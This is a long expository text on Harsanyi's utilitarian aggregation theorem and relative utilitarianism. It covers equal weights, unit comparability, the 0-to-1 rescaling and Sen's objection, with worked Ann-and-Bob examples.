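One way to make the weights equal is to require that F, the function that turns a list of individual utilities into social utility, be symmetric. In the town, F(x, y) = x + y is symmetric on the original scale. After we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, the same social ranking corresponds to F(x, y) = x + 0.1y, which gives 10 for the list (10, 0) and 1 for the list (0, 10). The town treats Bob the same in both cases. Whether F is symmetric depends only on the scale chosen for his utilities, so if the requirement holds, it holds by luck.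 The requirement also cannot serve as a premise, because Harsanyi's premises are about rankings and F appears only midway through the proof, as a consequence of Pareto indifference.

Symmetry can also involve situations the town never ranks. Swapping the entries of the library's list (8, 0) gives (0, 8), but no lottery over the three projects produces (0, 8), because Bob's utility never exceeds 5 on that scale.

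The other way is to rescale each person's utilities until all the weights equal 1. Mongin objects that separate rescalings are harmless only if the social ranking does not depend on them. An axiom requiring this independence must constrain the rankings for other profiles, which a theory of one profile cannot do. In a theory of many profiles, the axiom is the condition under which Sen's theorem allows only dictatorships. The objection defeats rescaling as an argument for equal weights. It is weaker against Broome, who uses rescaling to define which benefits are equal and does not claim to derive their equality from something else. A single profile could also yield equal weights if each person's own ranking fixed their scale, as in relative utilitarianism, which sets everyone's utility to 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best.

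### Fixed preferences, many scales

We can fix this by replacing the single social ranking with a rule that assigns a social ranking to every profile in some collection. In Mongin's 1994 version, the collection contains every possible profile of VNM utilities, so both people's tastes and their utility scales vary. The 2008 version by d'Aspremont and Mongin stays closer to Harsanyi. Ann and Bob keep their preferences, and the collection contains every profile of VNM utilities that represents those preferences.

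In the town, one such profile gives Ann 8, 6 and 0 for the library, garden and pool, and gives Bob 0, 3 and 5. Another gives Ann the same numbers and gives Bob 0, 30 and 50. The rule may rank the projects differently for these two profiles. Before, multiplying Bob's utilities by ten was only a change of notation. Now it means that, relative to the library's importance to Ann, the pool is ten times as important to Bob as in the first profile.

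For each profile, the social ranking must satisfy the expected utility axioms. Two more conditions connect the profiles with each other.

Relative Neutrality requires society's ranking of two lotteries to depend only on their lists of utilities. Suppose that on the original scale the garden has the list (6, 3), the pool has the list (0, 5), and society prefers the garden. Then society must prefer any lottery with the list (6, 3) to any lottery with the list (0, 5) under every profile.

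Pareto indifference follows. If lotteries x and y have the same list, then the pair x and y has the same lists as the pair x and x. Society must therefore rank x against y as it ranks x against itself, so x and y are equally good.

Relative Attainability requires that for any three lists of numbers, some profile in the collection and some three lotteries produce them. The town meets this condition. The lists that its lotteries produce fill a triangle, and since the collection includes every rescaling of Ann's and Bob's utilities, for any three points, some rescaled triangle covers them. For instance, multiplying both people's utilities by 10, then subtracting 40 from Ann's and 27 from Bob's, gives a profile with the same preferences in which one lottery over the three projects has the list (8, 0) and another has (0, 8).

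With these conditions, d'Aspremont and Mongin derive a social ranking of the lists. To compare two lists, they find a profile and two lotteries that produce them, and rank the lists as society ranks the lotteries. By Relative Neutrality, the result does not depend on which profile and lotteries they choose. Because Relative Attainability covers three lists at once, and the VNM utilities of a mixture are the mixture of the utilities, the ranking of lists inherits transitivity and strong independence from the ranking of lotteries. Given completeness and continuity as well, the argument that F is affine applies to this ranking and yields one set of weights for all profiles in the collection. These weights therefore cannot shift with the utilities they multiply, as Sen had complained Harsanyi's might.

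Mongin's earlier version assumes less about how profiles relate. It assumes only Pareto indifference and Arrow's condition that the social ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities for those two. From these he derives the neutrality condition by passing from one pair of lotteries to another through intermediate profiles. These profiles must be chosen with care, because VNM utilities cannot be set independently at every lottery. For example, each person's utility for a coin toss between the library and the pool must be halfway between their utilities for the two. If there are at least three outcomes, Mongin can always use intermediate lotteries whose utilities he can choose independently.

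The repair requires a premise that Harsanyi did not have. In 1955 he assumed nothing about how the social ranking would change if the utilities were different. Someone who thinks that it matters how people came to be badly off, or whether a project violates somebody's rights, will reject Relative Neutrality even if they accept unanimity for a single profile. The framework also doesn't determine which profile is correct for the town. It turns comparisons between Ann and Bob into a social ranking, but the comparisons have to come from somewhere else.

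### Independence is unit comparability

A ranking of lists respects unit comparability if, for any lists u and v, any list α of constants (one for each person) and any β > 0, u is at least as good as v exactly when βu + α is at least as good as βv + α. Mongin proved in 1994 that a ranking of lists respects unit comparability if and only if it satisfies strong independence, and d'Aspremont and Mongin repeated the result in 2008. This equivalence is the exact relation between expected utility theory and interpersonal comparisons.

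Unit comparability directly implies independence. Mixing u with a third list w in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives λu + (1 − λ)w. This multiplies every entry of u by λ and adds a constant for each person, equal to 1 − λ times that person's entry in w. Mixing v with w does the same to v, so by unit comparability the two mixtures are ordered the same way as u and v.

For the converse, assume strong independence. If β is less than 1, set w = α/(1 − β). Then βu + α is the mixture of u and w in proportions β and 1 − β, and independence gives the result. If β is 1 or more, enlarge the lists first and shrink them afterwards:

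1. The list u is a mixture of 2βu and the list of zeros, with probability 1/(2β) on 2βu, and v is the same mixture of 2βv and zeros. By independence, u is at least as good as v exactly when 2βu is at least as good as 2βv.
2. Mix both enlarged lists half and half with 2α. This gives βu + α and βv + α, and by independence the order is still the same.

For example, take u = (8, 0), v = (6, 3), β = 2 and α = (10, 100). The enlarged lists are (32, 0) and (24, 12). Mixing each half and half with (20, 200) gives (26, 100) and (22, 106). Doubling the original lists and adding 10 for Ann and 100 for Bob gives the same two lists.

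Harsanyi made a similar claim in 1955, in a passage that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote. He compares ethics with the theory of statistical decisions, saying that just as a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, a rational and impartial person must act as if they made quantitative comparisons of utility between people. The lemma makes this claim precise for rankings of lists. If society's ranking satisfies expected utility theory and depends only on the lists, then gains and losses are the only interpersonal information it can use.

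Mongin thinks that this works best as an argument against other views. Suppose someone accepts those premises but judges a society by its worst-off member. That rule makes (9, 0) and (0, 9) equally good, since the lowest utility in each is 0. Mixing each of them half and half with (0, 9) gives (4.5, 4.5) and (0, 9). The rule ranks (4.5, 4.5) higher, although independence requires indifference. Keeping the rule therefore means giving up either independence for society or the claim that only the lists matter.

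In their classic 1977 characterisation of utilitarianism, d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers assumed unit comparability outright. The economist Eric Maskin found this choice arbitrary, because it permits a separate constant for each person but not a separate multiplier. Mongin replied that unit comparability is a natural limit, since permitting separate multipliers as well forces a dictatorship. The lemma shows that anyone who accepts independence for the ranking of lists must also accept unit comparability. For the same reason, the theorem has no more ethical authority than the older characterisation. As d'Aspremont and Mongin say, it offers an alternative but equivalent set of axioms.

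They also consider an objection to reading the lemma as a result about comparisons. Unit comparability, as defined above, specifies which changes in the numbers make no difference, and this may seem weaker than saying that the ranking depends on whose gain is larger. For VNM utilities, the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose two profiles agree, for all people and all pairs of options, about whose gain is larger. Mixing lets us find for each person a pair of lotteries that gives them a gain of the same fixed size under the first profile. Because the profiles agree, these gains are also equal to each other under the second. Each person's utilities under the second profile are a multiple of their utilities under the first plus a constant, so the multiple must be the same for everyone. The profiles then differ only by a permissible rescaling, and society ranks the options the same way under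 both.

Still, a rule may ignore information it is allowed to use. Ranking lists by Ann's utility alone respects unit comparability and satisfies strong independence. Strong Pareto excludes that rule but allows one that gives Bob a weight of 0.001.

### The averaging proof

Anonymity for lists is the condition that a list is exactly as good as any rearrangement of its entries. On a scale with comparable units, this is a judgement about gains and does not require comparing levels. If (9, 0) and (0, 9) are equally good, then by unit comparability so are (9 + a, b) and (a, 9 + b) for any a and b. So a gain of 9 for Ann is worth as much as a gain of 9 for Bob, wherever they start.

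D'Aspremont and Mongin's equal-weights theorem states that if a ranking of lists satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and strong independence, one list is at least as good as another exactly when its sum is at least as large. They cite two existing proofs, one through the weighted version and one through the 1977 characterisation. The theorem can also be proved directly, without a theorem about weights. We can illustrate the direct proof by comparing (9, 0, 3) with (4, 4, 3) in a society of three.

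1. By anonymity, (9, 0, 3), (3, 9, 0) and (0, 3, 9) are all equally good. Each person is at 9 in one of the lists, at 3 in another and at 0 in the remaining one.
2. By strong independence, a mixture of equally good lists is exactly as good as they are. If p and q are equally good, then mixing both with q shows that ½p + ½q is as good as ½q + ½q, which is q. So the half-and-half mixture of (9, 0, 3) and (3, 9, 0), which is (6, 4.5, 1.5), is as good as either. Mixing this list with (0, 3, 9), in proportions ⅔ and ⅓, gives (4, 4, 4). Hence (9, 0, 3) is exactly as good as (4, 4, 4).
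3. By strong Pareto, (4, 4, 4) is better than (4, 4, 3), because the third person is better off and nobody is worse off. By transitivity, (9, 0, 3) is better than (4, 4, 3).

The same steps work for lists of any finite length. With n people, we rotate the entries of a list u through all n positions and mix the rotated lists one after another until each has probability 1/n. Everybody's entry in the result is the mean of u, so u is exactly as good as a list in which everyone has that mean. The same holds for v. Strong Pareto ranks the two level lists by their means, so u is at least as good as v exactly when its mean is at least as high or, equivalently, since the number of people is fixed, when its sum is at least as large.

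Ben_West gives an informal argument for the two-person case. A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each person an expected utility of 1, as does (1, 1) for certain, and he concludes that the group must find the toss and all three outcomes equally good. He lists only expected utility and Pareto indifference as assumptions, but acknowledges in a footnote that he also assumes indifference about who gets the 2. The conclusion depends on this assumption, since without it a group could give one person twice the weight of the other.

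In this example, the theorem ranks (9, 0, 3) above (4, 4, 3), even though one person in the first list is at 0 and nobody in the second is below 3. Egalitarians who accept anonymity can resist the second step in the same two ways as with the aggregation theorem. They can deny strong independence by holding that a lottery over the three rotated lists is fairer than any one of them, or deny Pareto indifference by holding that a guaranteed (4, 4, 4) is better than that lottery.

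### Starting from welfare levels

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use different information to derive equal treatment. They assume that welfare levels are comparable and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. These assumptions don't require knowing in advance whether a gain for Ann is as large as a gain for Bob.

By the aggregation theorem with strong Pareto, there are VNM utilities for Ann and Bob, with the weights already multiplied in, whose plain sum ranks social options. Let w and v be two welfare levels that either of them could have. The outcome with Ann at w and Bob at v is as good as the outcome with Ann at v and Bob at w, so

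u_Ann(w) + u_Bob(v) = u_Ann(v) + u_Bob(w).

Rearranging gives u_Bob(v) − u_Bob(w) = u_Ann(v) − u_Ann(w). Moving from w up to v therefore adds the same amount to social utility whether Ann or Bob makes the move. Since this holds for every pair of levels, Bob's utility at each level equals Ann's utility at that level plus a constant. The constant appears in every option's total, so it cancels when options are compared, and the same utility function can be used for both people.

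This removes the difficulty that we can't tell from the weights alone whether people are treated equally. A town that neglects Bob can still write its ranking with equal weights by shrinking his utilities, but raising him from w to v would then add less to the total than raising Ann from w to v, so swapping their levels would change it. The town's ranking therefore violates anonymity, however anyone writes the utilities.

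The argument needs outcomes in which Ann and Bob can trade places, so that each has exactly the level the other had. It also starts from the aggregation theorem in its usual form, so it relies on completeness and continuity as that theorem does.

### Continuity and completeness as consequences

The averaging proof does not use continuity. Its mixtures have particular proportions, such as ⅓, and it does not depend on what happens as a probability approaches zero. The resulting sum is nevertheless continuous. D'Aspremont and Mongin state more generally that anonymity implies continuity for a ranking of lists that respects unit comparability.

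Mongin's 1994 paper shows why anonymity can stand in for continuity. If we drop both but keep completeness, strong Pareto and strong independence, there are still weights, none negative and at least one positive, such that a list with a higher weighted sum is better. But two lists with the same weighted sum need not be equally good. For example, society might rank lists by Ann's utility and use Bob's only to break ties. Continuity rules out this ranking because a tiny gain for Ann would outweigh any loss for Bob. Anonymity rules it out because the ranking treats Ann and Bob differently.

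For anonymous rankings, the averaging proof does not need to assume completeness either. Mongin and d'Aspremont both assume that the social ranking is complete, though Mongin remarks in 1994 that completeness plays a limited role and suggests trying a version without it. The averaging proof requires the ranking of lists to be reflexive and transitive. Completeness then follows because each list is as good as a level list, and any two level lists can be ranked by comparing their values, which are real numbers.

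The ranking that puts one list above another only when strong Pareto does is a preorder and satisfies strong independence. It leaves unranked every pair in which one person gains and another loses, such as (9, 0, 3) and (4, 4, 3). Adding anonymity ranks all such pairs. Mongin judged that anonymity is necessary for the classical formula but "has a limited mathematical role". That is fair when completeness is already among the premises, because most of the utilitarian ranking is then in place. Without completeness, anonymity contributes most of the ranking, because it is itself a judgement about conflicts of interest. To say that (9, 0) and (0, 9) are equally good is to weigh a loss for Ann against a gain for Bob, so a sceptic who denies that such weighing is possible has no reason to accept anonymity.

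The proof relies on utilities being real numbers, and an individual ranking has a real-valued VNM utility only if it is complete and continuous. A theorist who keeps anonymity, strong independence and strong Pareto can therefore have a social ranking with gaps or infinite differences only if the individual scale has them too. The averaging steps still work when utilities are vectors, because they only require adding utilities and multiplying them by fractions. But in the last step, if the scale does not rank the vectors m and m′, strong Pareto does not determine whether a list with m for everyone is better than a list with m′ for everyone.

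*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) shows that expected total utility can still represent the social ranking in this setting. The result is for a finite population, allows utilities to be vectors, and requires one additional condition that holds automatically when rankings are complete. It involves no interpersonal comparisons, and any weights are already part of the utility functions. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, the individual preorder determines how society ranks lotteries, so it is the source of both interpersonal comparisons and incompleteness.

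## Rescaling each person's utility from 0 to 1

Normalising utilities can mean adjusting them to match comparisons we already accept. We did this when we divided Bob's utilities of 0, 30 and 50 by ten to fit judgements about when he and Ann are equally well off; different judgements would have required a different divisor. Normalising can also mean applying one formula to everybody and letting the result determine whose gain counts as larger. Relative utilitarianism does this by setting each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1, then ranking lotteries by the sum of these utilities.

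If u is any VNM utility for a person, and min u and max u are its lowest and highest values among the options, the rescaled utility of option x is

(u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u).

Rescaling u to (u − min u)/(max u − min u) gives the same result for all VNM utilities that represent the same preferences, because an added constant cancels in both differences and a multiplier cancels in the division. Bob's utilities of 0, 3 and 5 become 0, 0.6 and 1, as do utilities of 0, 30 and 50. If someone is indifferent between all the options, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. By the usual convention, they get 0 for every option.

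| Project | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Garden | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Pool | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The garden still comes first, as it did on the common scale, where the sums were 8, 9 and 5, but the library and the pool now tie. Rescaling divided Ann's utilities by 8 and Bob's by 5, so if the common scale was right, a unit of welfare now counts 1.6 times as much for Bob as for Ann.

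### Strength of preference as a probability

Karni and Weymark argue for this formula from a definition of strength of preference. For any lottery p, exactly one gamble between Ann's best and worst options is as good for her as p. Let Φ(p) be the probability of her best option in that gamble. For the garden, Φ is 0.75. Ann's strength of preference for p over q is Φ(p) − Φ(q). She prefers the library to the garden with strength 0.25, and Bob prefers the garden to the library with strength 0.6. Karni and Weymark also describe Φ(p) − Φ(q) as a price, meaning how much probability of her best option Ann would give up to have p instead of q.

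Φ is the same function as the 0-to-1 VNM utility, so the definition by itself adds no information beyond the preferences. The ethical content comes from an impartiality axiom about conflicts between two people. If Ann prefers p to q exactly as strongly as Bob prefers q to p, and everybody else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent between p and q. Karni and Weymark restrict the axiom to two-person conflicts because people may judge these more confidently than conflicts among many people.

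Their theorem keeps Harsanyi's setting, with one profile of preferences and one social ranking. If the individuals and society satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the individuals satisfy Independent Prospects, then the social ranking satisfies strong Pareto and impartiality if and only if it is relative utilitarian.

In the town, one comparison proves this. The aggregation theorem gives positive weights to Ann's and Bob's 0-to-1 utilities. Ann prefers the library to the pool with strength 1, and Bob prefers the pool to the library with strength 1, so by impartiality the two projects are equally good. Ann's weight therefore equals Bob's.

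In a larger society, such a pair of options may not exist, so the proof has to construct one for every two people. For two people, Carol and Dan, Independent Prospects guarantees a pair of lotteries that matters only to Carol and another that matters only to Dan. Suppose Carol's strength of preference within her pair is 0.6 and Dan's within his is 0.2.

1. Replace Carol's better lottery with a mixture that has a one-third chance of the better and a two-thirds chance of the worse. Her strength of preference falls to 0.2, and everybody else is still indifferent.
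2. Let p give Carol's improved lottery if a coin lands heads and Dan's worse lottery if it lands tails. Let q give Carol's worse lottery on heads and Dan's better lottery on tails. Carol prefers p with strength 0.1, Dan prefers q with strength 0.1, and nobody else minds.
3. By impartiality, p and q are equally good, so 0.1 times Carol's weight equals 0.1 times Dan's.

The same construction works for any two people, so all the weights are equal.

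### Equal weights from a single profile

In a 1998 survey, Mongin and d'Aspremont wrote that it seems impossible to derive equal weights without anonymity or some other condition that links different profiles. Their own multi-profile derivation uses such a condition. Karni and Weymark's theorem is a counterexample, because it assumes nothing about how society would rank the projects if Ann and Bob exchanged tastes. If we apply the theorem separately to many profiles, the weights on the 0-to-1 utilities are equal in each, so they cannot shift with people's tastes in the way Sen found objectionable.

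Mongin's objection that the scales within one profile are arbitrary does not apply here either, because each person's own preferences determine the 0-to-1 scale. This does not settle whether a 0.1 difference on Ann's scale matters as much as a 0.1 difference on Bob's. Karni and Weymark say explicitly that treating the two as equal is a normative assumption, which here replaces anonymity across profiles.

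They ask why we should not measure one person's strength of preference by the square root of the difference in Φ and another's by its cube, and give three replies. First, differences in probability are a natural measure, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had already found plausible. Second, VNM utilities make expected values easy to compute. Third, if Ann and Bob have equal and opposite claims over p and q, they still have equal claims over any two mixtures of p and q. This does not hold for other measures. Karni and Weymark call all three replies contentious.

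The third argument seems the best, but it supports less than the theorem needs. Suppose we multiply Ann's utility differences by 8 and Bob's by 5. Claims that are equal on this measure also stay equal when we mix the lotteries, because mixing shrinks both differences in the same proportion. All three arguments are reasons to measure preferences by VNM utility, but none is a reason to give Ann and Bob the same range.

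The form of the axiom does not determine the range of utilities either. The economist Raschka, whom Karni and Weymark discuss, starts with a ranking of differences in well-being, both between people and within one life. His impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent when one person's gain is as large as another's loss in that ranking, and he uses it to derive classical utilitarianism. Two theorists can therefore agree that equal and opposite claims balance but disagree about relative utilitarianism because they measure claims differently.

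### Other routes to the same rule

Karni had already derived relative utilitarianism in 1998 by comparing levels of utility. Each person faces their own lottery, and Karni assumes that two people are equally well off if they have the same chance of their own best outcome and otherwise get their own worst. Suppose Bob has an 80% chance of his best outcome and Carol has a 50% chance of hers. By Karni's axiom, it would be equally good if Bob had the 50% chance and Carol the 80% chance. Each person's utility must therefore have the same weight on the 0-to-1 scale.

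Uzi Segal's *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000) derives equal weights while keeping people's preferences fixed and varying the bundle of resources that society has to divide. A dictatorship gives the whole bundle to one person. If each person's utility is 0 when they have nothing and 1 when they have everything, the social value of a dictatorship is the dictator's weight. Society can therefore be indifferent about who the dictator is only if all the weights are equal.

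Other theorists vary the preferences and keep the options fixed. Arrow's independence condition requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weaken this condition, chiefly by no longer requiring society to ignore the intensity of preferences. Their version lets society disregard only redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for everybody. Deleting it does not change the set of attainable lists of utilities, so if only the lists matter, a change of mind about a redundant option should not affect how society ranks the rest. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with anonymity, continuity and a weak monotonicity condition.

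Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, tried to derive the same rule using an extended Pareto axiom. The axiom requires society to get the same result whether it combines everybody's preferences at once or first forms a collective preference within each group and then combines the groups' preferences. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, refuted part of the first theorem in the version published in 1998, and Karni and Weymark consider it an open question whether the characterisation is correct.

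Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, offer a simpler replacement, which infers the weights from a planner's choices. Suppose the planner is indifferent between p and q, and so is everybody except Ann and Bob. Moving from q to p raises Ann's Φ by 0.1 and lowers Bob's by 0.2, so Ann's weight must be twice Bob's. In general, the gain in Ann's Φ that offsets a one-unit loss in Bob's equals Bob's weight divided by Ann's. Independent Prospects and strong Pareto guarantee that we can find this rate from the planner's ranking for every two people, and the rate is the same whichever lotteries we use.

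Three axioms then restrict how the rates may vary from one profile to another:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences. This stops the planner from giving Ann extra weight because her tastes are unusual. If there are at least three people, each person's weight can then depend only on that person's preferences.
- Invariance: suppose everybody except Ann is indifferent between a, b and c, and Ann ranks b between the other two. If she changes her mind about where exactly b lies between them, the rates stay the same. A series of such changes, one option at a time, leads from any preference to any other, so Ann's weight is constant. The planner cannot reduce it because Ann has bad taste.
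- Anonymity: if we exchange people's preferences, the rates are exchanged too. This makes the constant weights equal.

The last axiom has to be approximate because two people with identical preferences violate Independent Prospects. Börgers and Choo therefore never allow Ann to have exactly the preferences that Bob could have. Instead, they require that when a profile comes close to exchanging Ann's and Bob's preferences, the rates come close to being exchanged too. They can construct a suitable collection of profiles if there are more than six times as many options as people.

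Karni and Weymark decide which claims are equally strong and infer that society should be indifferent. Börgers and Choo work in the opposite direction, inferring from the planner's indifference which claims the planner treats as equally strong. They describe their approach as positive and say that the ethical appeal of the axioms is irrelevant to it, so their theorem gives no reason to think that a planner who makes trade-offs at a different rate is mistaken.

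Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, extends the rule to people who disagree about probabilities. Society averages their beliefs and adds up their 0-to-1 utilities. The central axiom is that if society is indifferent between two options, and somebody who was indifferent between all options acquires preferences, society should side with this person. The axiom applies only if the person and society agree on how likely each option is to produce each outcome, which excludes agreements like Ann and Bob's bet on rain. It follows that a person's weight does not depend on anyone else's preferences. A version of Dhillon and Mertens's redundancy condition then makes the weights constant, and anonymity makes them equal. If everybody has the same beliefs, the theorem becomes a characterisation of relative utilitarianism much like Dhillon and Mertens's.

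### A bad option that changes the winner

Suppose Ann and Bob face a new choice between options a, b and c. Ann's utilities are already on the 0-to-1 scale, at 1, 0.6 and 0. Bob's raw utilities are 0, 5 and 10. After his are rescaled, b has the highest sum. Then someone proposes option d, worth 0.5 to Ann and −10 to Bob.

| Option | Ann | Bob, raw | Bob, rescaled without d | Sum | Bob, rescaled with d | Sum |
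|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| b | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0.5 | −10 | – | – | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding d makes a win. Ann and Bob both think d is worse than b, so nobody would choose it, and neither has changed their mind about a, b or c. But d doubles the distance between Bob's best and worst options, which halves every difference in his rescaled utilities. His preference for b over a shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, which is less than Ann's preference of 0.4 for a over b. Anyone who favours a therefore has a reason to add an option that Bob would hate.

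Karni and Weymark acknowledge the problem and give an example in which the new option is one person's favourite. They accept that such reversals are arguably an unsatisfactory feature of relative utilitarianism, which they compare to the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking.

One response is to fix the range in advance. Peitler and Schlag distinguish the menu of currently feasible options from the set of all options possible in a given setting, and characterise a version of relative utilitarianism for each. Both characterisations require society to satisfy the expected utility axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity. The proofs use polar options, each best for one person and worst for everybody else, like the library and the pool in the town. If a menu contains only polar options, society must be indifferent between them, so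 the weights must be equal.

The two versions differ in what society may ignore. An option is comparable to others if each person finds it as good as some lottery over them, possibly a different one for each person. Such an option lies within everyone's existing utility range. In the menu version, dropping comparable options from the menu does not change society's ranking of the rest, and society ignores preferences about options outside the menu. In the setting version, society ranks the feasible options the same way whatever else is on the menu, and ignores preferences about infeasible options only if those options are comparable. Option d is not comparable to a, b and c, because Bob thinks it is worse than any lottery over them.

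If d is one of the possible options, the setting version chooses a whether or not d is on the menu. The reversal disappears, but a beats b because of an option that may never be feasible. We then need to decide which options count as possible, and including one even worse for Bob would reduce his influence further. This decision is easiest in settings with natural limits.

Rescaling over only the options on the menu has worse consequences. When there are two options, everyone who is not indifferent gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so relative utilitarianism becomes majority rule. Peitler and Schlag use an example from Pearce to show that society needs information about other options. Four healthy children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while a fifth child dies a terrible death under x and is cured under y. But on a menu of just x and y, their own menu version gives x a score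 of 4 and y a score of 1. If the rescaling also covers options in which each healthy child dies, losing one toy barely lowers a healthy child's score, and y scores nearly 5 against 4 for x.

A rule that uses only VNM preferences cannot avoid some dependence on other options. Peitler and Schlag prove that no such rule can satisfy the expected utility axioms for society, strong Pareto and anonymity if it must also ignore preferences about options outside the menu and keep its ranking of the remaining options when others are removed. This defends relative utilitarianism against rival rules with the same inputs, but not against the view that we have other evidence about how much Bob stands to lose. If that evidence gave us a common scale, adding d would change neither Bob's gain from moving from a to b nor Ann's loss.

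### Differing capacities for well-being

The 0-to-1 scale also gives the same range to people who have very different amounts at stake. Suppose that Bob's utilities of 0, 30 and 50 for the three projects really were on the same scale as Ann's 8, 6 and 0. The pool would then be by far the best project, yet relative utilitarianism would still choose the garden, as it does when Bob's utilities are 0, 3 and 5. Someone who barely cares which project the town builds, but is not completely indifferent, counts as much as someone whose life depends on it.

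Karni and Weymark reply by appealing to the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". On this view, relative utilitarianism treats people as if they had equal capacities even if they do not. If Ann's welfare in fact had a larger range than Bob's, the rule would not add up their actual welfare. Karni and Weymark accept this, but respond that a sum of actual welfare might lack ethical appeal because it would favour people with a greater capacity for well-being.

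That is a reasonable egalitarian position about capacities. It is less convincing as a defence of a 0-to-1 scale for a particular decision, because Ann and Bob may be capable of equally good lives even though the choice of project matters enormously to one and hardly at all to the other. Robbins's postulate would support giving them equal utility ranges over all the lives they could lead, which is a much larger set of options than three buildings. The larger the set, the more the scale depends on how each person feels about extreme possibilities such as torture.

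A pricing example from Peitler and Schlag shows the effect of equal ranges. A monopolist with no production costs sells to students and adults. If it can charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. If not, everybody pays $30. The single price is better by the usual measure, consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. It increases total surplus from $71,250 to $82,500. Peitler and Schlag set each group's utility to 1 at a price of zero and to 0 when the price is so high that nobody in it buys. The single price then reduces a student's utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises an adult's from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices are better by this measure. The single price is better only if fewer than about 29% of the buyers are students.

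If the two groups are the same size, a dollar of surplus for students counts about six times as much on this scale as a dollar for adults, because the adults' maximum surplus is about six times as large. That may be a useful correction if adults will pay more only because they are richer. If they get more out of the product, the scale discounts a real benefit. The demand figures are the same in both cases, so the 0-to-1 formula gives the same result.

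Measuring utility by the smallest changes a person can notice avoids both problems. Francis Edgeworth, a utilitarian economist, proposed measuring pleasure this way in 1881. Karni and Weymark cite two later derivations of weighted utilitarianism, by Ng (1975) and by Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), that use just-noticeable differences to compare gains and losses. Adding d does not change how many noticeable steps separate a from b for Bob, and a person with a lot at stake may have many more steps between their best and worst options than someone who hardly cares. But this unit favours people who make fine distinctions. If Ann can distinguish twenty grades of an experience and Bob only ten, her range is twice as long as his, and it isn't obvious that she gains twice as much from it. Treating every noticeable step as equally valuable, whoever experiences it, is an ethical assumption of the same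 kind as treating every range as equally long.

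## Whether the summed utilities measure well-being

Suppose Ann's and Bob's VNM utilities have the same zero and unit, and equal weights. Classical utilitarians add up well-being, so Harsanyi's sum matches theirs only if equal increases in well-being always correspond to equal increases in VNM utility. Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the theorems but deny that Harsanyi gave any reason to believe this condition holds.

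### The objection

The argument has four steps:

1. The expected utility axioms are conditions on a ranking of lotteries. They require Ann's ranking to be consistent in certain ways, and they do not mention amounts of well-being.
2. VNM utilities are not the only functions that represent that ranking, since any increasing transform of them, such as their cubes, does so too. VNM utilities are convenient for calculation, but it doesn't follow that they measure how well off Ann is.
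3. Utilitarians compare sums of well-being. To be sure that sums of VNM utility always give the same ranking, we need each person's VNM utility to be a fixed multiple of their well-being plus a constant.
4. Harsanyi's premises guarantee only that the two put sure outcomes in the same order.

In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), Sen illustrates the gap with an invented dialogue. One speaker asks another to rate how well off two people are in social states x and y, from 0 for the worst position to 10 for the best. The other gives two sets of numbers.

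| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in x | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Welfare in y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| VNM utility in x | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| VNM utility in y | 0 | 10 | 10 |

This speaker recommends x and obeys the expected utility axioms, but does not rank states by total welfare. A utility of 7 for a welfare of 5 means that the speaker finds a certain welfare of 5 as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of 0. The gamble has an expected welfare of 7, so the speaker is cautious about welfare, and the summed utilities reflect this caution.

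Harsanyi had accused Sen of wanting a social welfare function that is non-linear in VNM utilities. Sen replied that such a proposal would be grotesque. Social value in the dialogue is linear in VNM utility but non-linear in welfare, and Sen did not think that discussing welfare required discussing VNM utility. He thought an axiomatic defence of utilitarianism would have more content if it started further from its conclusion.

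Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish Sen's point that VNM utility may be the wrong quantity from Weymark's related point that the sum depends on a choice of notation. If we represent everyone's preferences by the cubes of their VNM utilities, the same social ranking is given by the sum of the cube roots of these new utilities. Whether the formula looks linear therefore has no ethical significance. Weymark's point doesn't require an independent idea of how much well-being people have.

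### When VNM utility is the square root of well-being

Suppose well-being has its own scale, and everyone's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being. A fifty-fifty gamble between well-being levels 9 and 1 then has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, which is the utility of level 4. The gamble is therefore as good for Ann as level 4 for certain, although its expected well-being is 5.

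| Well-being of Ann, Bob | Total well-being | VNM utilities | Sum of VNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 10 | 3, 1 | 4 |
| 5, 4 | 9 | 2.24, 2 | 4.24 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 2.24, 2.24 | 4.47 |

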